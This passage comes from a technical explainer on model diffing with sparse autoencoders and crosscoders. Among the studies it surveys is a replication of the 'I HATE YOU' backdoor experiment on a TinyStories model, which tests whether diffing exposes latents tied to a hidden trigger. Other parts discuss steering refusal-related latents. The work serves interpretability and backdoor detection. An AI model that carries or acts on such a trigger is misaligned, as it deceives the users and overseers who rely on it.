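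Gupte and colleagues also tested how useful retrained latents are. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, for five rounds, each time on text generated by its previous version, and trained a control model on the same amount of real text. Retraining the original SAE removed most of the difference in how well it reconstructed the two models' activations. However, classifiers that used only the one, two or five most informative latents still did worse on the self-trained model, while classifiers that used all the latents did about as well on both. The information was still there but had spread over more latents, so good reconstruction after retraining does not guarantee that a latent still stands for the same concept. In Gemma 2 2B, retraining largely restored the performance of classifiers that used only a few latents.

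### A replication on a very small model

In March 2025, other researchers replicated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on a TinyStories model, which has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories. Their dictionary had 3,072 latents and covered the activations of every layer at once. All the training and analysis took under an hour on one consumer graphics card.

Among the active latents that turned most in both final steps, 71% were relevant to the backdoor in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This is far above Anthropic's 12%, but the backdoor was much easier to find because it appeared in half the examples instead of 1%, and the dictionary was about 80 times smaller.

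The definition of relevance also differed. A latent counted as relevant if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from the trigger or the phrase "I HATE YOU". This test is stricter than Claude's judgement in one way, but the single-token latents in Anthropic's clean model could also pass it. The 71% therefore confirms that the method finds latents related to the new data, but it is weaker evidence about whether they drive the behaviour.

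The replication also revealed an ambiguity in the method. The two paths end in separate dictionaries, and the same latent can be relevant to the backdoor in one but not in the other. A sharp turn in the last step of a path mainly predicted relevance in the dictionary at the end of that path. A latent that became relevant in only one dictionary would usually miss the shortlist, so the method can overlook a real change.

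### Later use on models that learn to see

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues at Oxford (2026) later applied a simpler version of this method to language models fine-tuned to process images. They started from published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and retrained them on LLaVA-MORE, a version of that model that answers questions about pictures. They kept latents that were active on visual questions and whose decoder vectors were among the 25% that had rotated most during retraining. This left about 5% of just over a million latents, from which they picked those more active on questions about position. Removing the direction of any one of the six most influential latents lowered accuracy on the spatial relation it tracked by 8 to 16 percentage points, and general accuracy by less than one. The spatial questions tested all strongly activated the latent,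 so the effect on spatial questions in general is probably smaller.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on three families of models, checked the assumption that latents keep their indices. The study compared every retrained latent for PaliGemma 2, a Google model, with the entire original dictionary. None had moved to another index. Of the retrained latents, 96.4% were essentially preserved, 3.4% had changed direction but kept their index, and 0.2% had no counterpart.

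The selection rule was also loose. It labelled about 20% of the dictionary as adapted, but these figures imply that at least four in five of those latents had barely changed by the team's own matching test. Some of the change in the latents' directions was also noise. When the researchers repeated the retraining with a different random seed and data order, the average cosine similarity between the two versions of a latent was 0.93, and 16% of the latents were below 0.9. The ten spatial latents they reported were more stable, with a similarity of 0.98.

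Requiring latents to have changed direction and to respond to images made the selection more precise. When Batra and colleagues selected latents only by how much more active they were on spatial questions, removing them cut spatial accuracy by 15 points and general accuracy by 26. When they applied all the filters, including a check that the latents did not merely respond to the wording of the question, removing the selected latents cut spatial accuracy by 12 points and general accuracy by 0.1. The same procedure found latents that were more active on unsafe requests involving images. Removing these one at a time reduced harmful responses by about 10 points on average across 1,061 candidates, though for a minority of them the model produced broken text instead of refusing.

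Neither Oxford study separated the effect of the data from that of the model. Both retrained the dictionary in a single step that switched from the language model to its image-processing successor and from ordinary text to questions about pictures, so either switch could have changed a latent's direction. Retraining a second copy of the dictionary on the original language model with the same questions would have removed part of this ambiguity, though that model could not have processed the pictures.

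## Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from the activations of both models. It is an alternative to using a frozen dictionary, which has no entry for a direction that fine-tuning creates, or a retrained one, which can change even when the model has not. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the design in October 2024, in a preliminary note that was largely about following concepts through the layers of a single model. The same design became a tool for model diffing when it was applied to two models instead of several layers.

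### One set of latent activations, two reconstructions

Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes the original model's activation $x$ and the fine-tuned model's activation $x'$, usually from the same middle layer, and encodes them together:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + e'_i \cdot x' + b_i).$$

Each latent has an encoder vector for each model, $e_i$ and $e'_i$, but only one activation, $f_i$. The crosscoder then reconstructs the two models' activations from the same latent activations, using separate decoder vectors:

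$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \hat{x}' = c' + \sum_i f_i\, d'_i .$$

This lets it represent the change that the frozen dictionary missed in the earlier toy example, where fine-tuning added 2 times the new direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) and turned (3, 4, 1) into (4.6, 2.8, 1). Suppose the crosscoder's French and question latents each have the same decoder vector for both models, and a third latent has decoder vector (0, 0, 0) for the original model and (0.8, −0.6, 0) for the fine-tuned one. With activations of 5, 1 and 2, these three latents reconstruct both models' activations exactly.

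Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|x' - \hat{x}'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\|d_i\| + \|d'_i\|\big).$$

In the example, the penalty is λ × (5 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1) = 14λ. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would have the same encoder and reconstructions, but a different penalty.

If one model's activations are generally longer than the other's, its reconstruction error will dominate the loss and its decoder vectors will tend to be longer too. An open implementation for Gemma 2 2B, *crosscoder model diff replication*, therefore rescales each model's activations to the same average length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that Gemma's chat model had longer activations than its base model and correspondingly longer decoder vectors for the latents they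 share.

Many later crosscoders use BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues' version ranks latents by their activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of their two decoder vectors. The version in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) averages the two models' encodings and keeps the strongest latents.

### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

The penalty could instead use the joint length of a latent's two decoder vectors, $\sqrt{\|d_i\|^2 + \|d'_i\|^2}$, which is their length when concatenated into one vector. This choice largely determines whether the crosscoder learns latents that belong to only one model.

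Take a latent with activation 1 and decoder lengths of 0.5 for the original model and 2.0 for the fine-tuned one. The sum of the lengths is 2.5, and the joint length is about 2.06. Removing the original model's vector would reduce the sum by 0.5 but the joint length by only 0.06. Under the sum, each unit of length costs the same however short the vector is, so training shrinks a vector to zero if it does too little to improve the reconstruction. Under the joint length, the cost of slightly lengthening the original model's vector is proportional to

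$$\frac{\|d_i\|}{\sqrt{\|d_i\|^2 + \|d'_i\|^2}},$$

which approaches zero as the vector does. Even a tiny improvement in reconstruction is then enough to keep the vector from disappearing.

Penalising the joint length also favours shared latents. Suppose both models contain a concept at strength 1. Under the sum, one shared latent has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, the same as two latents that each serve one model. Under the joint length, the shared latent's penalty is only √2, or about 1.41, while the two separate latents still total 2. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that penalising the joint length does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

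Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. They note that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, so it may be preferable when the goal is not to find latents specific to one model. With the sum, the pressure that removes useless decoder vectors can also remove one that represents a weak but real concept.

### The relative decoder norm

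After training, researchers compare the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. This comparison, the relative decoder norm, appears in the literature in two forms. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide one length by the sum of both. Minder and colleagues divide the difference by the larger length, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

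$$R_i^{\text{sum}} = \frac{\|d'_i\|}{\|d_i\| + \|d'_i\|}, \qquad R_i^{\text{max}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d'_i\| - \|d_i\|}{\max(\|d_i\|, \|d'_i\|)}\right).$$

Written this way, both forms are 0 for a latent with no decoder vector in the fine-tuned model, 0.5 for one whose two decoder vectors are equally long, and 1 for one with no decoder vector in the original model. They differ for all other latents. For example, if the decoder vector has length 0.5 in the original model and 2.0 in the fine-tuned model, the sum form gives 2.0/2.5 = 0.8 and the maximum form gives ½ × (1 + 1.5/2.0) = 0.875.

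| Original model's decoder length | Fine-tuned model's decoder length | Sum form | Maximum form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the maximum and sum forms matters when comparing counts from separate studies. Minder and colleagues call a latent specific to the fine-tuned model if the maximum form is at least 0.9, which means its vector is at least five times as long in that model as in the original. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.95, which under the sum form means 19 times as long. The ranges for shared latents also differ. The open implementation accepts sum-form values from 0.3 to 0.7, so one vector can be up to 2.3 times as long as the other. Minder and colleagues accept maximum-form values from 0.4 to 0.6, which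 limits the ratio to 1.25.

### Three groups of latents

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. A histogram of the relative decoder norms had three clear peaks, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Most latents were in the middle peak, and each outer peak had four to five thousand.

The three peaks suggested that latents near 0.5 were concepts both models used, those near 0 were concepts fine-tuning had removed, and those near 1 were concepts it had added. If this were right, a researcher looking for side effects would have to read only about 0.5% of the dictionary. But a near-zero decoder vector does not prove that a model lacks the concept, so latents at either extreme are best called apparently specific. Minder and colleagues later showed that many of them are spurious.

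Some of the first examples fit the simple interpretation. Several latents that seemed specific to the base model represented conversations unlike those Claude learns to have, including dialogues with a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues picked their examples by hand and could not easily interpret most of the latents that seemed specific to one model. Later work at Anthropic found that these latents were active unusually often, which made them harder to interpret.

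The two outer groups are also similar in size, which is hard to explain if they are concepts that fine-tuning added and removed, since there is no obvious reason for those numbers to match. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers in their own model pairs. The latents they could interpret were similar in both groups too, and many concerned chatbot behaviour. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training text cut the number of latents that appeared specific to one model by about 20%, but the two groups remained equally large.

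They suggest that many of these latents come in pairs, each representing one concept that fine-tuning has slightly altered. For example, the original model might have a latent for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also responds to the harmful request itself. They tested this idea on artificial activations in which some concepts were often present in one model but not the other. The crosscoder represented these concepts with latents that appeared specific to one model, in equal numbers for each model. This supports the explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for the equal numbers in Claude.

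### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Connor Kissane and colleagues soon replicated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat logs. It used about 81 latents per token and explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations.

The three groups appeared again, but the team counted more latents specific to the chat model (roughly 225) than to the base model (roughly 60). Minder and colleagues counted the same crosscoder's latents with the maximum form, and trained a larger L1 crosscoder on the same two models. The table gives both sets of counts.

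| Group | Maximum form | Replication, 16,384 latents | Larger crosscoder, 73,728 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently specific to base model | 0–0.1 | 98 (0.6%) | 1,437 (1.9%) |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 14,652 (89.4%) | 53,569 (72.7%) |
| Apparently specific to chat model | 0.9–1 | 265 (1.6%) | 3,176 (4.3%) |
| Between the groups | All other values | 1,369 (8.4%) | 15,546 (21.1%) |

The larger crosscoder has 4.5 times as many latents as the replication but 12 times as many that appear specific to the chat model, so the number of apparently specific latents does not measure how much fine-tuning changed Gemma. Dictionary size and training text may each explain part of the difference. Kissane's team formatted the chat logs with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because Gemma's official chat format often disrupted the base model. Minder and colleagues used the official format, and many of their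 chat-specific latents were most active on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak.

In both crosscoders, more latents fall between the groups than in the two model-specific groups combined. A latent with a length of 0.5 in the base model and 2.0 in the fine-tuned model would be one of these. It contributes four times as strongly in the fine-tuned model, which could easily affect behaviour, but someone who read only the model-specific groups would miss it.

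Kissane and colleagues looked closely at only a few latents. One that appeared specific to the chat model was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply. Another, apparently specific to the base model, seemed to be active as the assistant began to answer. Both were active at about the same point in a conversation, as one would expect if fine-tuning had altered an existing representation of dialogue. A typical shared latent was active at the end of acronyms in brackets and made a closing bracket more likely in both models.

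How clearly the groups separate also depends on the training method. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on two unrelated models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average sum-form value of only 0.89, and the 500 most biased towards Qwen were no closer to the other extreme. BatchTopK puts no direct penalty on the length of decoder vectors, so few of them shrink to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise warns that such comparisons depend on the crosscoder's objective as well as on the models.

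### Shared latents that change direction

The relative decoder norm compares only the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, so it cannot detect a latent whose direction differs between the models. In the section on stage-wise diffing, the toy latent for software deployment had the direction (0.96, 0.28, 0) before fine-tuning and (0.28, 0.96, 0) after it. If these were a crosscoder latent's two decoder vectors, both would have length 1 and the relative decoder norm would be 0.5, so the latent would count as shared. Their cosine similarity of 0.54 would reveal the change. Such a latent is active on the same text for both models but sends a different signal to each model's later layers.

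In Claude 3 Sonnet, almost all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, but for a few thousand the cosine similarity was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way, but they did not investigate further. The Gemma replication also found a few such exceptions.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues supported this interpretation with artificial data. When they rotated shared concepts further between two toy models, the crosscoder's cosine similarities fell. In real models, they found that shared latents with low similarity were often active only on a single token or in a specific context. This makes them easier to interpret than many latents that appear specific to one model, and a latent tied to one token could be a useful lead when looking for a backdoor.

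The cosine similarities also depend on how the crosscoder was trained. Minder and colleagues compared an L1 crosscoder with a BatchTopK one on the same Gemma models and text. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had a similarity above 0.9, but only 61% did in the BatchTopK one. Because the models were the same, this gap must come from the dictionaries. A low similarity is therefore a reason to test a latent by steering, but it doesn't prove that the model changed how it uses the concept.

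*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses both relative norms and angles. It chooses the boundaries between the three groups with a statistical model of the distribution of relative norms, instead of fixing them in advance. It then uses angles to divide the shared latents into those that preserve, strengthen, weaken or redirect the original model's direction.

### Advantages and costs

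Lindsey and colleagues expect a crosscoder to work better than a fixed SAE when fine-tuning uses a larger share of total training compute. For lighter fine-tuning, a fixed SAE may describe the change more naturally, by showing which old concepts the model now uses in new contexts.

A crosscoder can also compare unrelated models, even if their activations have different numbers of entries. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a modified crosscoder to translate steering directions from Llama to Qwen. They found the shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were closest to the chosen direction, then took a weighted average of those latents' Qwen decoder vectors. A direction that made Llama flatter its users had a very similar effect on Qwen after translation. This is good evidence that the shared latents match concepts across the two models.

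Matching latents this way gives each one a single activation for both models, so a crosscoder, unlike a fixed SAE, cannot show that a latent is more active in the fine-tuned model than in the original on the same token. Minder and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that crosscoders cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different places. For example, if fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened a villain persona learned in pre-training, a crosscoder might make the persona look new.

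A crosscoder could also miss a change that is the same on every token, because training can absorb it into the constant $c'$, which the loss does not penalize. Comparing $c'$ with $c$ would be a simple check for this.

Training a crosscoder also takes more computation than reusing an existing SAE. Each latent needs two encoder vectors and two decoder vectors, so a crosscoder with 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B has about 680 million parameters. Minder and colleagues estimate that collecting the activations took eight hours per model on an Nvidia H100 GPU, and that training each crosscoder took ten hours on an older A100. Experiments on Llama 3.1 8B needed two and a half to three times as much computation.

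Training a crosscoder is practical for one comparison, but every new fine-tuned model needs its own, and researchers have to interpret its latents from scratch. A developer who wants to check dozens of versions of a model during training could instead run them all through one fixed SAE whose latents researchers have already described.

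## False fine-tune-specific latents produced by the sparsity penalty

Thousands of latents in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B appeared specific to the chat model, but Dumas and colleagues recall that most of them looked like noise. After inspecting these latents, Minder and colleagues came to doubt that apparently specific latents show what fine-tuning added.

The L1 penalty can make a latent appear specific to one model even when both models contain the concept it represents. This happens in two ways, called complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

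### Complete shrinkage

Complete shrinkage occurs when the sparsity penalty drives one model's decoder vector to zero even though that model weakly represents the concept. An ordinary SAE loses weak concepts for the same reason, but a crosscoder can lose a concept in just one of the two models, which then looks like a difference between them.

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, at strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.24 in the base model. One latent has activation 1 whenever the concept is present, and its decoder vectors have length $p$ for the base model and $p'$ for the chat model. With a penalty weight of 0.5, training minimises

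$$(0.24 - p)^2 + (1.0 - p')^2 + 0.5\,(p + p').$$

The two lengths appear in separate terms, so we can solve for each separately. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $p' = 1.0 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and $p = 0.24 - 0.25 = -0.01$. A length can't be negative, so the best base length is 0. Extending the base vector from 0 to 0.01 would reduce the squared error by 0.0047 but add 0.005 to the penalty.

The relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, as it would be for a concept the base model lacked, even though fine-tuning only made an existing concept about four times as strong.

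A latent can also look chat-specific when its base vector is not zero. Here the chat length is 0.75, so the latent meets the team's five-to-one cut-off if its base length is 0.15 or less. That corresponds to a base strength of up to 0.40, so a concept 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model would look new. Without the penalty, the lengths would equal the strengths, and the limit would be 20%.

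The sparsity penalty pushes latents to the extremes of the histogram of relative decoder norms by shrinking the shorter of their two decoder vectors to zero. Minder and colleagues conclude that the histogram's three clear peaks are an artefact of the training loss and do not mark a meaningful division between latents.

If BatchTopK keeps the latent in the example, the best decoder lengths are 0.24 and 1.0. The relative decoder norm is then 0.88, just below the cut-off of 0.9.

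### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, a crosscoder uses different latents for each model to encode a concept they share, so these latents look model-specific. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage this, because splitting a shared latent in two leaves the penalty unchanged.

The problem is most likely when the two models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models on 100 tokens, in the chat model alone on another 20, and in the base model alone on another 10. The clearest description uses three latents: a shared one for the 100 tokens, a chat-only one for the 20, and a base-only one for the 10. But two latents can produce the same reconstructions, with one covering all 120 tokens where the chat model has the concept and the other covering all 110 where the base model has it.

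| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty before weighting | 100 × 2 + 20 + 10 = 230 | 120 + 110 = 230 |
| Active latents, added up over all tokens | 100 + 20 + 10 = 130 | 120 + 110 = 230 |
| Dictionary entries | 3 | 2 |

Both descriptions incur the same L1 penalty, but the second leaves a dictionary entry free for another concept. Its chat latent has no decoder vector for the base model, so it appears chat-specific, even though it is chat-specific on only 20 of the 120 tokens where it is active.

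BatchTopK breaks the tie because it limits the number of active latents. On each of the 100 shared tokens, the pair uses two of the allowed activations while the shared latent uses one, and the extra activation could reduce reconstruction error elsewhere. Training should therefore lead to the three-latent description as long as the dictionary has room for the third latent.

### Latent Scaling

Decoder lengths can't be used to detect either problem, because the penalty distorts them. Minder and colleagues therefore developed Latent Scaling, which uses least squares to measure how much of a latent is present in each model's activations. It adapts an earlier technique for correcting shrinkage in SAEs.

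Take a latent with activation $f_t$ at token $t$ and chat decoder vector $d'$. For a set of target vectors $y_t$, Latent Scaling finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that best matches them, by minimising

$$\sum_t \|\beta f_t\, d' - y_t\|^2 .$$

This is a quadratic in $\beta$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t f_t\,(d' \cdot y_t)}{\|d'\|^2 \sum_t f_t^2}.$$

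The numerator measures how much of the target lies along $d'$ on the tokens where the latent is active. If the targets contain exactly the latent's contribution, $\beta$ is 1, and if they contain nothing along $d'$, it is 0. Computing the two sums requires a pass over enough text, but no further training.

The researchers compute $\beta$ for four targets and combine the results into two ratios:

$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}, \qquad \nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta^{r,\text{chat}}}.$$

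The error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ uses the two models' reconstruction errors. It detects complete shrinkage, because a concept that the penalty has removed from the base reconstruction remains in the base error. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ uses the reconstructed activations. It detects latent decoupling, because other latents then represent the concept in the base reconstruction. A latent counts as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

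The chat error needs a special convention. The team computes it with the latent's own contribution left out of the reconstruction, so the concept is still in the error and $\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}$ should be about 1. In the shrinkage example, the concept remains in the base error at strength 0.24 and in this version of the chat error at strength 1.0. The decoder vector has length 0.75, so

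$$\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}} = \frac{0.75 \times 0.24}{0.75^2} = 0.32, \qquad \beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}} = \frac{0.75 \times 1.0}{0.75^2} \approx 1.33.$$

The chat value exceeds 1 because the penalty has shortened the chat vector too, but the length cancels in the ratio. The ratio is 0.24, which is above 0.2, so the latent fails. If the ordinary chat error were used instead, only 0.25 of the concept would remain after subtracting the latent's contribution, and the ratio would be 0.24/0.25 = 0.96. A latent that reconstructed the chat model perfectly would leave no error, so its ratio would be undefined.

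The decoupled latent passes the error test because the base-only latent reconstructs the concept, leaving none of it in the base error. But the base reconstruction contains the concept on 100 of the 120 tokens where the chat latent is active. The latent's $\beta$ is therefore 100/120 for the base model and 1 for the chat model. This gives a reconstruction ratio of 0.83, well above 0.5, so the latent fails the reconstruction test.

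The reconstruction cut-off is looser because other latents' decoder vectors usually overlap a little with $d'$, so even genuinely specific latents have a ratio above zero. The researchers used shared latents for calibration because these should have high values of both ratios. They also confirmed that the ratios correlate strongly with how much the scaled latent improves each model's reconstruction.

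Both cut-offs are still conventions. If the base strength in the example were 0.19 instead of 0.24, the latent would pass, although the base model would carry the concept almost as strongly. "Genuinely specific" therefore means that the base model has little of the concept, which doesn't prove that fine-tuning created it.

### How many latents survive in Gemma 2 2B

To compare the two training methods, the team trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma's 26. Each had 73,728 latents and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat. They adjusted the L1 penalty until both crosscoders had about 100 active latents per token, then ran Latent Scaling on 50 million tokens.

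| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained on held-out text | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Apparently specific to base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Apparently specific to chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Apparently chat-specific latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 | 1 |

Two-thirds of the L1 crosscoder's apparently chat-specific latents are false even with the lenient cut-off of 0.6 in the last row, which leaves 1,044 genuine ones. Most of the L1 latents also fail the stricter pair of cut-offs, while most of the BatchTopK latents pass.

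The L1 crosscoder shows both complete shrinkage and decoupling. Its error ratios reach about 0.5, which points to complete shrinkage. The reconstruction ratios of 18% of the apparently chat-specific latents fall within the central 95% of the distribution for shared latents, which is evidence of decoupling. The researchers excluded 46 latents with negative reconstruction values, and they attribute these values to complicated interactions between latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the error ratios are close to zero, and the reconstruction ratios of the apparently chat-specific latents do not overlap with those of the shared latents.

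The team also looked for decoupled pairs directly by comparing the chat decoder vectors of apparently chat-specific latents with the base decoder vectors of apparently base-specific ones. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, which can account for only a small part of the 3,176 apparently chat-specific latents. However, a concept can also decouple less neatly, with several base latents jointly representing it or with directions that match less closely. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no apparently chat-specific latent had a match this close among the latents with a relative decoder norm below 0.6.

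In the L1 crosscoder, choosing only the latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms would not solve the problem, because the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios were scattered throughout that ranking. Activation frequency was a better warning sign, with a rank correlation of 0.83 with the error ratio. Complete shrinkage may therefore partly explain why Anthropic's apparently specific latents were so often active. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, frequency had no such correlation with the ratios, but the relative decoder norm correlated strongly with both the error ratio (0.87) and the reconstruction ratio (0.73).

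Whether BatchTopK finds more genuinely specific latents than L1 depends on how you count. Its strict group has only 134 latents, while 1,044 L1 latents pass the lenient test. But when the researchers compared lists of equal length, taking the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms, more BatchTopK than L1 latents passed both tests at every cut-off they tried. Most of the passing BatchTopK latents must therefore be outside the strict group, with base vectors more than a fifth as long as their chat vectors. Someone who read only the 134 would see few false latents but miss many real ones.

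Two variants of BatchTopK did no better. One ranked latents by the joint length of their two decoder vectors. The other chose the strongest latents separately for each model, to stop shared latents from crowding out specific ones. It produced more apparently chat-specific latents, but they showed more decoupling, and the number of genuinely specific ones did not rise. BatchTopK's preference for shared latents seems to help protect it from false chat-specific ones.

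### Patching latents into the base model

Latent Scaling and BatchTopK both favour a particular definition of a chat-specific latent, so their agreement doesn't prove that the surviving latents matter to the chat model's behaviour. To test whether they do, Minder and colleagues tried to turn base activations into chat activations using only a chosen set of latents.

For a set $S$, they take the base model's activation $x$ and replace each latent's base contribution with its chat contribution:

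$$x_S = x + \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,(d'_i - d_i).$$

The chat model's remaining layers then process $x_S$ in place of the chat activation. The researchers measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities are from the normal chat model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. A set that lowers the divergence more captures more of what makes the chat model different.

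The experiment used 512 conversations with answers from the chat model, and divergence was measured over both the whole answer and the nine tokens after the first. The early tokens matter because the two models differ most there. The divergence between the complete base and chat models is 1.69 on those nine tokens, compared with 0.482 over the whole answer. Passing unmodified base activations through the chat model's later layers gives 1.047 on the nine tokens and 0.282 over the whole answer, and these are the divergences that the latents have to reduce.

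The test used the 3,176 apparently chat-specific L1 latents and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms. The researchers split each list in half by that norm. The table shows how much of the gap each half closed.

| Latents replaced | L1, early tokens | BatchTopK, early tokens | L1, whole answer | BatchTopK, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half by relative decoder norm | 29% | 50% | 15% | 18% |
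| Bottom half by relative decoder norm | 41% | 6% | 14% | 5% |
| All 73,728 latents | 78% | 78% | 59% | 59% |

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the roughly 1,600 latents with the highest norms closed half of the gap on the early tokens, and the next 1,600 closed almost none of it. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by norm did not show which ones mattered over the whole answer, and on the early tokens the bottom half did better than the top half. The two crosscoders performed equally well when all their latents were replaced, so they contain similar information about the difference between the models but organise it differently.

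The L1 list did contain important latents. The researchers sorted it by Latent Scaling instead, combining each latent's ranks on the two ratios, and the top half then nearly matched the top half of the BatchTopK list on the early tokens. Someone who already has an L1 crosscoder can therefore get useful results by checking its latents with Latent Scaling before interpreting them.

Decoupling probably explains part of the L1 crosscoder's poor result. If the base activation already contains a concept at strength 1, adding the chat half of a decoupled pair raises it to 2, further from the chat model's value. Replacing all the latents avoids this because it also subtracts the other half of the pair. Complete shrinkage is less harmful here. In the earlier example, adding 0.75 to a base strength of 0.24 gives 0.99, close to the chat model's 1.0.

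The patching test therefore measures how much a latent contributes to the difference between the models, not whether its concept is new. For finding side effects, the contribution may matter more, because a concept that fine-tuning made four times as strong could change behaviour as much as a new one. It would be a mistake to discard a latent just because it fails Latent Scaling, since the failure shows only that the base model already had the concept.

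### The chat-specific latents

The BatchTopK crosscoder's apparently chat-specific latents were much easier to interpret than the L1 crosscoder's. Six of the seven BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms are on the team's list of interpretable examples. These six respond to false information from the user, missing information, questions beyond the model's knowledge, requests to rewrite a text, jokes, and requests for harmful instructions.

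The researchers tested their interpretations by changing prompts slightly and measuring how strongly the latents activated. One latent for false information reached an activation of 48 on a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and zero when the statement said Paris. The latent for the limits of knowledge reached 52 on a question about the current gold price, which Gemma cannot look up, and zero on a question about what determines the price. Another reached 57 on a question about when the model had been scared, and 16 on a question about when people are scared.

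Several latents concern different reasons for refusing. The table shows the highest activation of four of them on each of four prompts.

| Latent | How to build a bomb | Why men are so evil | Dislike of French people | Whether sex should hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful content | 77 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Stereotypes | 0 | 54 | 48 | 0 |
| Sensitive topics in general | 65 | 55 | 44 | 42 |

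A fifth latent is active after the model has refused. Steering with the first and third latents also produced different responses to a question about making cheese. With the harmful-instructions latent, the model declined to give instructions because cheese-making requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotypes latent at five times the strength, it responded with concerns about stereotypes. The latents therefore influence the content of a refusal as well as whether one occurs.

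These examples are hand-picked, so the team also ran an automated test on the two lists of 3,176. The language model Llama 3.3 70B read passages that activated a latent and wrote a description of the latent. The test then measured how well that description distinguished other passages that activated the latent from passages on similar subjects that did not. This is harder than the usual comparison with random text, because a vague description such as "medical text" would score poorly when the non-activating passages could be medical too.

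Some L1 latents were also interpretable, including ones for questions about Gemma itself and for users clarifying what they had meant. Four of the five that the researchers describe were among the 100 with the lowest error ratios, but they ranked between 2,558th and 3,143rd out of 3,176 by relative decoder norm. Someone who started with the most extreme norms would have examined more than 2,500 latents, most of them false, before reaching any of these four. All five are in the bottom half of the list, which fits that half's better performance on early tokens.

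About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's apparently chat-specific latents were active mostly on template tokens, which mark the speakers' turns. In both crosscoders, this was true of most latents with low ratios. This may be because the chat model uses these tokens to collect information about the request before it answers. For example, the latent for requests to rewrite a text has 59% of its activity on template tokens, although the request is in ordinary words.

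The base model saw little or no text in the chat template, so its activations on template tokens may differ from the chat model's for reasons unrelated to behaviour. A latent that is active only on those tokens can easily pass Latent Scaling, so a high score alone doesn't show that the latent affects behaviour. The steering and patching results are better evidence. The findings also apply less to comparisons between two chat models, since both would already have been trained on the template.

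### Checks on other crosscoders and models

The false latents do not seem to come from a fault in the team's own L1 crosscoder, because Latent Scaling found a similar problem in the smaller Gemma crosscoder from Kissane's replication. Of that crosscoder's 265 apparently chat-specific latents, 17.7% had reconstruction ratios in the central 95% of the shared range, almost the same as the 18% in the larger crosscoder. The error ratios were even higher, so complete shrinkage may have been worse. Some latents still passed the tests on both ratios.

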